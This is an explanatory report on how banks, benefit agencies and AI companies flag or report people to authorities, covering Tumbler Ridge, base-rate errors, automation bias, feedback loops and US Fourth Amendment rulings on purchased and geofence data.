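The systems that hurt the most people didn't lose the most business. Cybercheck lost in court because defendants on murder charges have lawyers and a right to contest the evidence. Thomson Reuters' score stopped more than 600,000 valid claims, yet the governor wanted to keep the software, and Telangana kept using the technology behind its cancellations. People waiting for unemployment money or cheap rice mostly dealt with the problem individually, on a website or at a counter.

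Detroit is the clearest example of an agency that paid compensation. In 2024 the city gave Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Clearview also settled, but over its collection of photographs, not a wrongful arrest. The settlement, approved in 2025, gave a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, to the people whose faces it had collected, so their compensation depends on how well Clearview does.

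## When does a company report its own users to the authorities?

In the cases so far, officials wanted information about someone and a company supplied it. Banks, photo services and chatbot developers also report their customers without a request from officials. The law requires some of these reports, and companies make others by choice.

### Suspicious activity reports

American banks must watch their customers' transactions for signs of crime. Software checks each account against fixed rules, and often against the customer's usual activity, and alerts an analyst at the bank to anything unusual. The analyst either closes the alert or investigates. If the bank has reason to suspect that transactions worth $5,000 or more involve the proceeds of crime, it must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, normally within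 30 days.

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,600 in cash every Friday. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting up deposits to avoid that report is a crime, so the bank's software will probably flag her. She may have an innocent reason, such as an insurance policy that covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that deposits just under $10,000 do not by themselves require a report of suspicious activity. But an analyst who hasn't seen her insurance policy will find it easier to report her than to rule out a crime.

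The law bars the bank from telling the customer about the report, and an employee who does can face criminal charges. She also can't easily sue, because federal law protects banks from liability for reporting, and some courts have held that this protection applies even when a bank reports in bad faith. Failing to report is much riskier for the bank than reporting. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its money-laundering controls, including leaving most of its transactions unmonitored, and paid about $3 billion.

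Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.7 million reports in fiscal year 2024. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their reporting in 2017. That year they reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, investigators typically followed up on 4 percent of reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. So a report nobody acted on can turn up years later, when an officer searches for the café owner's name.

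### Britain checks benefit claimants' accounts

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in December 2025, lets the Department for Work and Pensions order banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules for them. The power applies first to universal credit, pension credit and employment and support allowance. For instance, someone with more than £16,000 in savings generally can't get universal credit, so a bank can search for accounts that receive it and hold more than that. Because the government sets the criteria, nobody at the bank has to suspect a customer.

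A balance above the limit doesn't prove fraud. The money may be compensation for an injury, which doesn't count toward the limit for a year, or belong to the claimant's mother, who shares the account. Banks are not allowed to send details of individual transactions, which limits the intrusion but also leaves out entries that might explain the balance. An official must therefore look into each case before stopping a benefit. An independent reviewer also reports on the scheme every year.

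The government expects the whole Act to save £1.5 billion over five years. It planned to start the bank checks with a small number of banks and extend them gradually, so the early results will cover only some claimants.

### Photographs and the child protection clearinghouse

Online companies in the United States must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress chose as the national clearinghouse, and NCMEC passes them to the police. A 2024 law also requires companies to report the trafficking and online enticement of children. Companies don't have to look for any of this, but most large ones do.

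Companies use two methods to find images of child abuse. Hash matching turns an image into a short code and compares it with the codes of images that people have judged to be illegal. A match means the file is almost certainly a copy of a known image. A classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse, based on examples that people have labelled. It can find children whom nobody has yet identified, but it classifies images that no person has seen.

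NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports in 2024, and AI developers now file them too. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses both methods on material that users upload, and it reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its page *Trust & transparency*. These figures don't show which company has the bigger problem, because ChatGPT has far more users and the companies count different things.

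In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the *New York Times* called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs so that a doctor could look before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Mark's phone had copied the pictures to Google, whose classifier flagged them, and a human reviewer upheld the flag. Google closed Mark's account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts and phone number, which was also with Google.

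San Francisco police then got a warrant for everything Google held on Mark, including his searches and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He couldn't reach Mark, because Mark's phone and email no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. A human reviewer at Google had looked at the same pictures to check the software's result, but didn't know about the doctor.

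### May the police open a file that nobody has looked at?

The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches restrains the government, not private companies, so Google can scan its users' files without a warrant. Under the private-search rule, the police may then repeat the company's search without a warrant but not go beyond it. The Supreme Court applied the rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. This rule is separate from the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to someone else. The Court took up that doctrine again in *Chatrie*.

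Hash matching makes the private-search rule hard to apply. Software often finds the match and sends the report without any employee opening the file. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an officer who opens it is repeating the company's search or making a new one:

| Case | What happened | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) | AOL's software matched one of four images in an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four | NCMEC acted for the government and went beyond AOL's search |
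| *Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | A detective opened two files that Google's software had matched | No warrant needed, because the match made it virtually certain what the files showed |
| *Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | An agent opened four attachments that Google's software had matched | The agent needed a warrant, because he learned more than Google had told him |
| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | Police opened a file that Google's software had matched | Police needed a warrant, but prosecutors could use the evidence because officers had acted in good faith |

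Courts have even disagreed about the same search. A California state court upheld the search in *Wilson* when it reviewed Wilson's separate state conviction, but the Ninth Circuit later held it unlawful.

The *Miller* court seems right that a match with a known image leaves little doubt about the file, but the *Wilson* court also seems right that an officer learns more by looking at a picture than by reading a label. The disagreement matters little in practice for matches, since a match usually gives police enough evidence to get a warrant. It matters more for classifiers, because the *Miller* court relied on the fact that a person had already judged a copy of the image, which isn't true of a new picture such as Mark's. Companies can avoid the problem by having an employee view each file before reporting it, but that means paying people to look at images of child abuse all day.

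### What AI companies tell the police

Conversations are harder to judge than images. A child sexual abuse image is illegal almost regardless of why someone has it, while a message about shooting people could be part of a novel, a joke or a plan. American law doesn't generally require companies to report threats of violence, so each AI company sets its own threshold for reporting them.

OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scans conversations and may report users to the police. Al-Sibai describes the angry response in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags conversations and trained staff read them in context. Staff can dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for a deeper investigation. The company notifies police when it finds "an imminent and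 credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company gave no baseline. The figure is little help in judging their accuracy without knowing how many conversations OpenAI's staff reviewed or what police found when they followed up. OpenAI has promised to publish a first report on its safety work in early 2027.

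Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The policy doesn't specify when the company will do so. Markus Brinsa, a consultant, complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that outsiders can't see who makes the decision or what threshold they use. Google and Meta also reserve the right to go to the police over a risk of serious physical harm.

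Police records show only part of what Anthropic does. The company reported threats against its staff and offices to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, and five of those threats came from Claude conversations or customer support chats, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police information that identified the user, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

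One user wrote that he was bringing explosives to the office that afternoon. Anthropic told police the next day, and its analyst said he didn't consider the threat credible because no attack had happened. Another user, in Oklahoma, was angry about a refund and wrote that he would come with his pistol. An employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and judged the threat credible. The user later said the company had done the right thing. In August, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive in his sights. He later said he was joking, and the employee who spoke to police mainly wanted the incident on record.

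Anyone who receives a threat may report it, and Anthropic had reason to be nervous. But the company was the reported victim, the witness and the holder of the suspect's account, and nobody independent had read the conversation before the police received his name.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a woman in Florida who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and, the next day, that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) explains in *You are never truly anonymous* that software flagged the messages and reviewers passed them on. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a diary.

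Her explanation also raises a legal question, because the Florida law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. Writing in a paper diary does not meet that condition, so the case may depend partly on whether she knew that Anthropic's staff could read what she typed.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, before killing herself. Around two dozen others were injured.

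Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's software had singled out her ChatGPT account. One of the families' lawsuits, quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody. She opened another, which the company says it discovered only after police released her name.

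Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company hadn't reported the account because staff had found no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a date. Under the new criteria, she said, it would have reported the account. She described the work on the criteria as several months old, which suggests that it began before the attack. She didn't mention any review of the accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old criteria.

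Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI to a meeting two days before the letter. The company promised them a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses. It could later change these promises. In September, British Columbia's attorney general was still asking the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

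The province also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco, alleging that he and other leaders had overruled safety staff. Some of the families instead allege in their lawsuits that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, made the decision. Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI's Jason Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. The plaintiffs agree that someone at the company made the decision, but they can't yet say who it was.

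In December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. California courts have recognised that duty since the 1970s, when they ruled on the case of a student who killed a woman in 1969 after telling his therapist he intended to. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

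The comparison with a therapist partly favours OpenAI. A therapist knows her patient and can ask another question, while the company had only text from one of its hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI had chosen to look for planned violence, and its employees had read this account. The 1,800 refusals could help its defence, but each may also have been a chance to notice the user's second account.

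It isn't clear whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the attack. According to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned.

### When police ask for the conversations

Information also moves when investigators come to the company. OpenAI discloses data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The requests are rising quickly:

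| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, without conversations | 224 | 620 |
| Conversations and other content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

In 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details and 62 of 75 requests for content. It did so for only one of ten emergency requests, so it doesn't simply accept a government's word that a case is urgent. Anthropic has similar rules and says it tells users about requests unless it believes the law forbids telling them.

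A prompt can also identify the person who wrote it. In 2025 *Forbes* reported on a DHS investigation into the administrator of a child abuse site on the dark web. The suspect had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, and agents used a warrant to ask OpenAI who had written them. That request concerned one suspect. A demand for everyone who had asked a chatbot about a particular building would be much closer to a Webloc search, which finds the phones inside an area drawn on a map.

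### Who pays for each kind of mistake

A company can report someone harmless or stay silent about someone dangerous, and a stricter threshold makes the first mistake less common but the second more common. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations, five of them by people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 40 users, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, it refers 200, including four. The looser rule may save the victims of two more attacks, but police will also visit 158 more harmless people. Some of those visits will be risky because the officers will be armed and expecting a killer.

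| Kind of report | What silence can cost the company | What a wrong report can cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity report | Fines, which can reach billions of dollars | Very little, since the law protects it |
| Abuse material reported to NCMEC | Fines if it knew | Very little, since the law protects it |
| AI company's referral over violence | Lawsuits such as those over Tumbler Ridge | Lost trust, and perhaps a lawsuit |

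Only the first two have settled rules, and both favour reporting. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win, AI companies, like banks, will have a reason to report whenever they are unsure. If they lose, a company that reads a plan for violence and does nothing may face no legal consequence, and the victims' families and the public will bear the harm.

More reporting could also reduce the number of warnings, because people with violent thoughts sometimes tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell a person, and they may stop if they expect the police to visit them. Nobody knows how often those conversations calm someone down.

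Mistakes are hard to correct, even when they are obvious. OpenAI lets people appeal the closure of an account, but its published process includes no way to withdraw a report already sent to the police. Mark didn't get his account back, even with a police report that cleared him.

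## How often are such inferences wrong, and does human review catch the errors?

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how accurate the software is and how rare the trait is. Suppose a government screens 10 million visa applicants, 1,000 of whom are real threats, with a test that is right about 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of everyone else. The test flags 990 of the threats and 1 percent of the 9,999,000 harmless applicants, or 99,990 people, so only about one flag in 100 is right.

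The vendor could still truthfully advertise the test as 99 percent accurate. For even half of the flags to be right, the test would have to clear 99.99 percent of harmless applicants. A second, equally good test of the flagged people would leave about 980 threats and 1,000 harmless people flagged, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. An analyst who reads the same posts as the software, and knows that the software flagged the applicant, does not provide an independent test.

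The results look much better for common traits, such as mistakes in benefit payments:

| Who is screened | Share with the trait | Test is right for | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million visa applicants | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 10 million benefit files | 1 in 10 | 99% | 990,000 | 90,000 | 92% |
| 10 million benefit files | 1 in 10 | 80% | 800,000 | 1,800,000 | 31% |

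Few real tests reach 99 percent. With the 80 percent test, officials would open more than two files with nothing wrong for every faulty one. That may be acceptable if a clerk spends ten minutes on each file before anyone stops a payment, but California stopped payments before checking the files.

### What audits of commercial data have found

Advertisers pay extra for brokers' data, so they have a reason to test it. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield's *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (2019) examined more than 90 ready-made audiences from 19 data brokers in three field tests. The tests covered age, gender, and interest in sports, travel and fitness, according to INFORMS's *Researchers Lift the Curtain Behind the Black Box of Data Broker Records*.

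Accuracy varied greatly. One advertising campaign reached its intended audience 59 percent of the time, according to the summary in *Frontier Papers*. In another test, the brokers' profiles picked out the right kind of person 24.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 26.5 percent for a random choice.

Brokers often have to guess even basic facts such as age and gender from browsing. Neumann and Tucker, in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, give the example of someone who looks at retirement homes online. A 40-year-old woman choosing a home for her father would have the same browsing history as an 80-year-old choosing her own. They also found that brokers were less likely to have accurate profiles of poorer people, who are the most likely to deal with a benefits office.

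The 2019 audit is old and covered advertising audiences. Addresses taken from phone bills or bank accounts are probably right more often. Comparable public audits of the products that governments buy are hard to find.

Record matching goes wrong more often for some groups than for others. A shared surname is much weaker evidence that two files describe the same person when the surname is common than when it is rare. In 2021 the US consumer finance regulator pointed out that more than 12 million Latinos share 26 surnames. Clerks may also spell the same Arabic or Bengali name in different ways when they transliterate it, so one person's files may not match.

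Wisconsin used matched records to find voters who seemed to have moved, and sent them postcards. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber et al., 2021) found that at least 4 percent of those who didn't reply voted from their old address in 2018, which means they hadn't moved. This error was twice as common among minority voters as among white voters. The true error rate must be higher, because the count misses people who hadn't moved but didn't vote.

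### Can software tell what a post means?

Officials who vet social media want to know what a writer supports or intends. Researchers have run many tests of software that tries to identify what a writer supports, a task they call stance detection. Several of these tests use posts about Israel and the Palestinians, the subject behind the student visa cases.

In *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), Aldous, Biswas and colleagues ran a contest in which teams sorted English posts into pro-Palestinian, pro-Israeli and neutral, and Arabic posts by their position on two related issues. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) compared three methods on Telegram messages. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label Reddit comments. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) tested whether software could recognise threats,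 hate speech and other harmful content in Arabic.

The table gives their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. A high score means that a system finds most of the posts in a category and rarely puts other posts there.

| Material | Best model trained on similar posts | Models without that training |
|---|---|---|
| English posts, Aldous and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Arabic posts, Aldous and colleagues | 0.87 | No figure |
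| Telegram messages | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Harmful content in Arabic | 0.90 | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| Reddit comments | No figure | 0.88 |

Most of the models without special training were small or old, and the leading systems of late 2026 would probably do better. A buyer would still need to know whether a product had been trained on the relevant language and platform, because such training made a large difference in most of these tests.

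Better models won't remove every problem, because the labels used to test them are also uncertain. Aldous and colleagues labelled their English posts by the search that found them, so a post containing "I stand with Israel" counted as pro-Israeli. They then deleted the slogan and tested whether the software could recover the label. A post that quoted the slogan to mock it would have been mislabelled. People who write slogans are also easier to classify than someone who writes a careful article in a student newspaper.

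Neutral posts are the hardest to classify, and mistakes about them would affect people who hadn't taken a side. On Telegram, the methods rarely disagreed about which side a message took, but they often disagreed about whether it took one. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) found that language models tended to misread ambiguous Bangla news articles as favouring the government.

The software also misses hostility. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) found that models labelled "Keep up the good work, losers" as harmless, and that a Spanish insult lost its force in translation. In the Arabic test, even the best model confused threats with insults, which police need to tell apart when deciding whether to visit. *IYKYK* (2025) found that general language models couldn't consistently recognise or explain in-group slang from two extremist platforms,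 though specialised training and prompts helped considerably.

Here too, software that is usually right can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare. The English contest used equal numbers of posts from each category, but supporters of a banned group would be a small minority of visa applicants. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants have posted support for a banned group, and the software correctly classifies 95 percent of those who have and 95 percent of those who haven't. It would flag 190 supporters and 490 others.

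The more posts someone has written, the more likely the software is to flag at least one by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts, and its mistakes are independent, someone with 500 harmless posts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one flag.

A researcher can tolerate such errors. GPT-4o mini agreed with human labels on about 87 percent of the Reddit test comments, and the study went on to measure stance in 2.7 million comments. The same error rate would misclassify about 350,000 of them, but the overall trend might still be right. An official deciding on one student's visa needs the label to be right for that student. Aldous and colleagues warn that their labels are not reliable evidence of what an individual believes, and they discourage using models trained on their data for surveillance.

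### Rotterdam's model, tested by outsiders

The consulting firm Accenture built a model that gave each welfare recipient in the Dutch city of Rotterdam a fraud risk score, and the city investigated people with the highest scores. According to the Pulitzer Center, Rotterdam took over development in 2018 and suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries in search of such a system, asking for the code, the finished model and its training data. Rotterdam's officials were unusually forthcoming, and they also sent the reporters some key information by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*).

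With all three, Lighthouse and *WIRED* could run the model themselves. They tested it on anonymised data about the city's residents (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). They could also change one fact about a person, such as gender, and see the effect on the score.

They found that the model discriminated by gender and ethnicity. It could discriminate by ethnicity without a field for it because it used people's command of Dutch, which is often a proxy for ethnicity. Its inputs ranged from address to hobbies and mental health history, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. For some inputs, the model used only whether a caseworker had written a remark, so praise and criticism could count the same.

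The test showed which people the model flagged as suspicious, but it could not show how much fraud the model missed, because the city knew about fraud only among people it had investigated.

Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model. In 2025 Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported that the city had found and corrected a bias against people with a migration background. In a live trial, the corrected model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city gave up the project.

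### Does it help that a human decides?

Agencies usually respond to such findings by saying that the software only advises and a person decides. This safeguard works only if the person can tell when the advice is wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 the cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The experimenters then gave them advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries, with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

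When the advice came from an AI and participants could have checked the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9 percent. Skill may explain this gap as much as military training does, since the cadets had done much better in the practice round (77 percent correct against 52 percent). The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made little difference to the civilians.

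These rates may be low because participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who sees a score at the top of a file has no answer of her own yet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. Benefits officials face the same kind of extra work when they can accept a fraud flag with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it.

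Reviewers also pass on a system's bias. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice equally often whether or not the AI was designed to be fair, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), though the fair version did reduce gender bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people chose candidates from each group at equal rates without AI advice, but chose a racially biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90 percent of the time when it advised them.

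People can also follow advice selectively. Participants who had to assess teachers did not generally defer to a prediction that contradicted other evidence. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an often negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

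#### Ben Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies. Its author, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the result rather than on the vendor or the managers who chose the tool.

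Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. Planners often just assume that the oversight works. For example, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI that flags mistakes in food benefit files, and assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real mistakes they look at. That is reasonable for a simulation, but under Green's proposal an agency would have to measure the rate.

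### When reviewers do catch mistakes

The evidence against human review is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. Studies of experts doing work close to their real jobs found weaker effects or none. The Living Library describes interviews with frontline officials, most of whom combined a tool's advice with their own judgement. Some ignored the advice, and few simply deferred to it.

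Green acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about child neglect see a risk score for each family. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score.

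*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a different kind of help. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never answered a lawsuit, often over a debt, and a reviewer has to check that the creditor's papers meet the requirements. An AI assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages, which raised their accuracy by about five percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over 25 percent. They also made 48 percent fewer mistakes about the debtor's address.

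The assistant did the search for reviewers and cited the pages it used, so a reviewer who doubts an address can check the page. A fraud score of 87 comes with no such source. Reviewers in the food benefit simulation would also have something specific to check, because each flag would name a suspected mistake.

Reviewers also need time and the freedom to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding the system not harm a reviewer's career. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green told the *Financial Times* that reviewers often have many cases and little time.

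In the visa example, spending ten minutes on each of the 100,980 flags would take one analyst 16,830 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Because about 99 flags in 100 are wrong, she would get used to dismissing them and might dismiss a real threat. As the software improves, reviewers may instead become less careful about accepting its flags. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

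### How a flag seems to confirm itself

The feedback loop that academics warned about in Durham can arise even when the people flagged are no more likely to break the rules than anyone else. Suppose 5 percent of claimants in each of two districts break a rule. Guided by a score, an agency sends inspectors to 900 homes in the first district and 100 in the second. They find 45 offenders in the first and five in the second. If the agency trains the next version of the score on those 50 cases, the software will treat the first district as having nine times as many offenders, and the agency will send even more inspectors there.

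*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, models police patrols using an urn that holds a ball for each past crime in two districts, with a different colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If 6 percent of patrols find a crime in one district and 5 percent in the other, the urn fills with the first district's colour until almost every patrol goes to that district, even though it has only slightly more crime.

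The same thing can happen to one person. If the agency tells the broker that its officers found Ana at Mill Lane, the broker can mark the address as verified and sell it with more confidence. Also, if an agency records everyone who doesn't answer a letter as a fraudster, its fraud score will appear to work well in its own data.

Ensign and colleagues suggest giving a discovery less weight when it comes from a place the police were already likely to visit. In the two-district example, the agency could get a similar result by comparing the rate of offenders caught per inspection, which is 5 percent in both districts, instead of the total number caught.

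An agency can also choose some of its checks at random. If officials checked a random 1,000 of the 10 million benefit files and found mistakes in about 100, they would know that roughly one file in ten was faulty, and could tell whether the flagged files were worse. Random checks work less well for very rare traits. A random sample of 1,000 visa applicants would include a real threat only about one time in ten, and inspectors would have to inconvenience the others without any reason to suspect them.

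## Does buying data free the US government from needing a warrant?

Federal agencies that buy location data have generally acted as though they don't need a warrant to do so. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence, and the warrant must describe what the police may search. These rules apply only if what the officers do counts as a "search". If buying a phone's location history isn't one, the Fourth Amendment doesn't require agencies to get a judge's approval or suspect anyone of a crime first.

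The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on whether the government needs a warrant to buy data, but in June 2026 it rejected one of the main reasons agencies had given for not needing one.

### Records that someone else holds

Early American courts treated a search as a physical intrusion on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the FBI's recording of a man's calls from a public phone booth was also a search. The Court has since protected privacy that a person expects and society accepts as reasonable.

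The Court then created a large exception, the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), unrelated to the 2020 *Miller* case about Google's image matching, the government got a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because anyone who reveals his affairs to a bank risks the bank passing them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled on his home phone.

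*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The records located him about 101 times a day, though only to within an area of an eighth of a square mile or more. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people don't really choose to share their phone's location, because they need a phone to take part in modern life, and that such records let police trace anyone's past movements.

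The Court called its decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, did not decide whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant, and did not consider collection for national security. Agencies could therefore argue that *Carpenter* didn't apply to them.

### The credit union robbery

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Camera footage and witnesses suggested he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police couldn't identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside an area drawn on a map, and sent it to Google. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

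The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres, for one hour. Google first supplied data on 19 users without their names. The police chose nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had been over two hours, inside and outside the circle. The police then asked for the names of three of them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

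In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion for five of them, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan answered that two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that officers could pick any two hours they liked from a record of everything. The government also argued that Location History was optional, so Chatrie had volunteered his movements. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. She added that almost everything on a smartphone requires some opt-in, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

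The Court left it to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, including whether there was probable cause for each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each one precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps unlawful, because the warrant let officers choose whom to look at more closely. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

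Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered while relying in good faith on a defective warrant. Most of the Fourth Circuit's judges already thought this exception applied to him.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joining parts of his opinion. He objected that the decision would make no difference to Chatrie and concerned an obsolete technique. Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Alito compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a detailed record of a client's trips in return for advice on where to go. He wrote that a nineteenth-century grand jury could have demanded that record, and the client could not have challenged the demand as a search.

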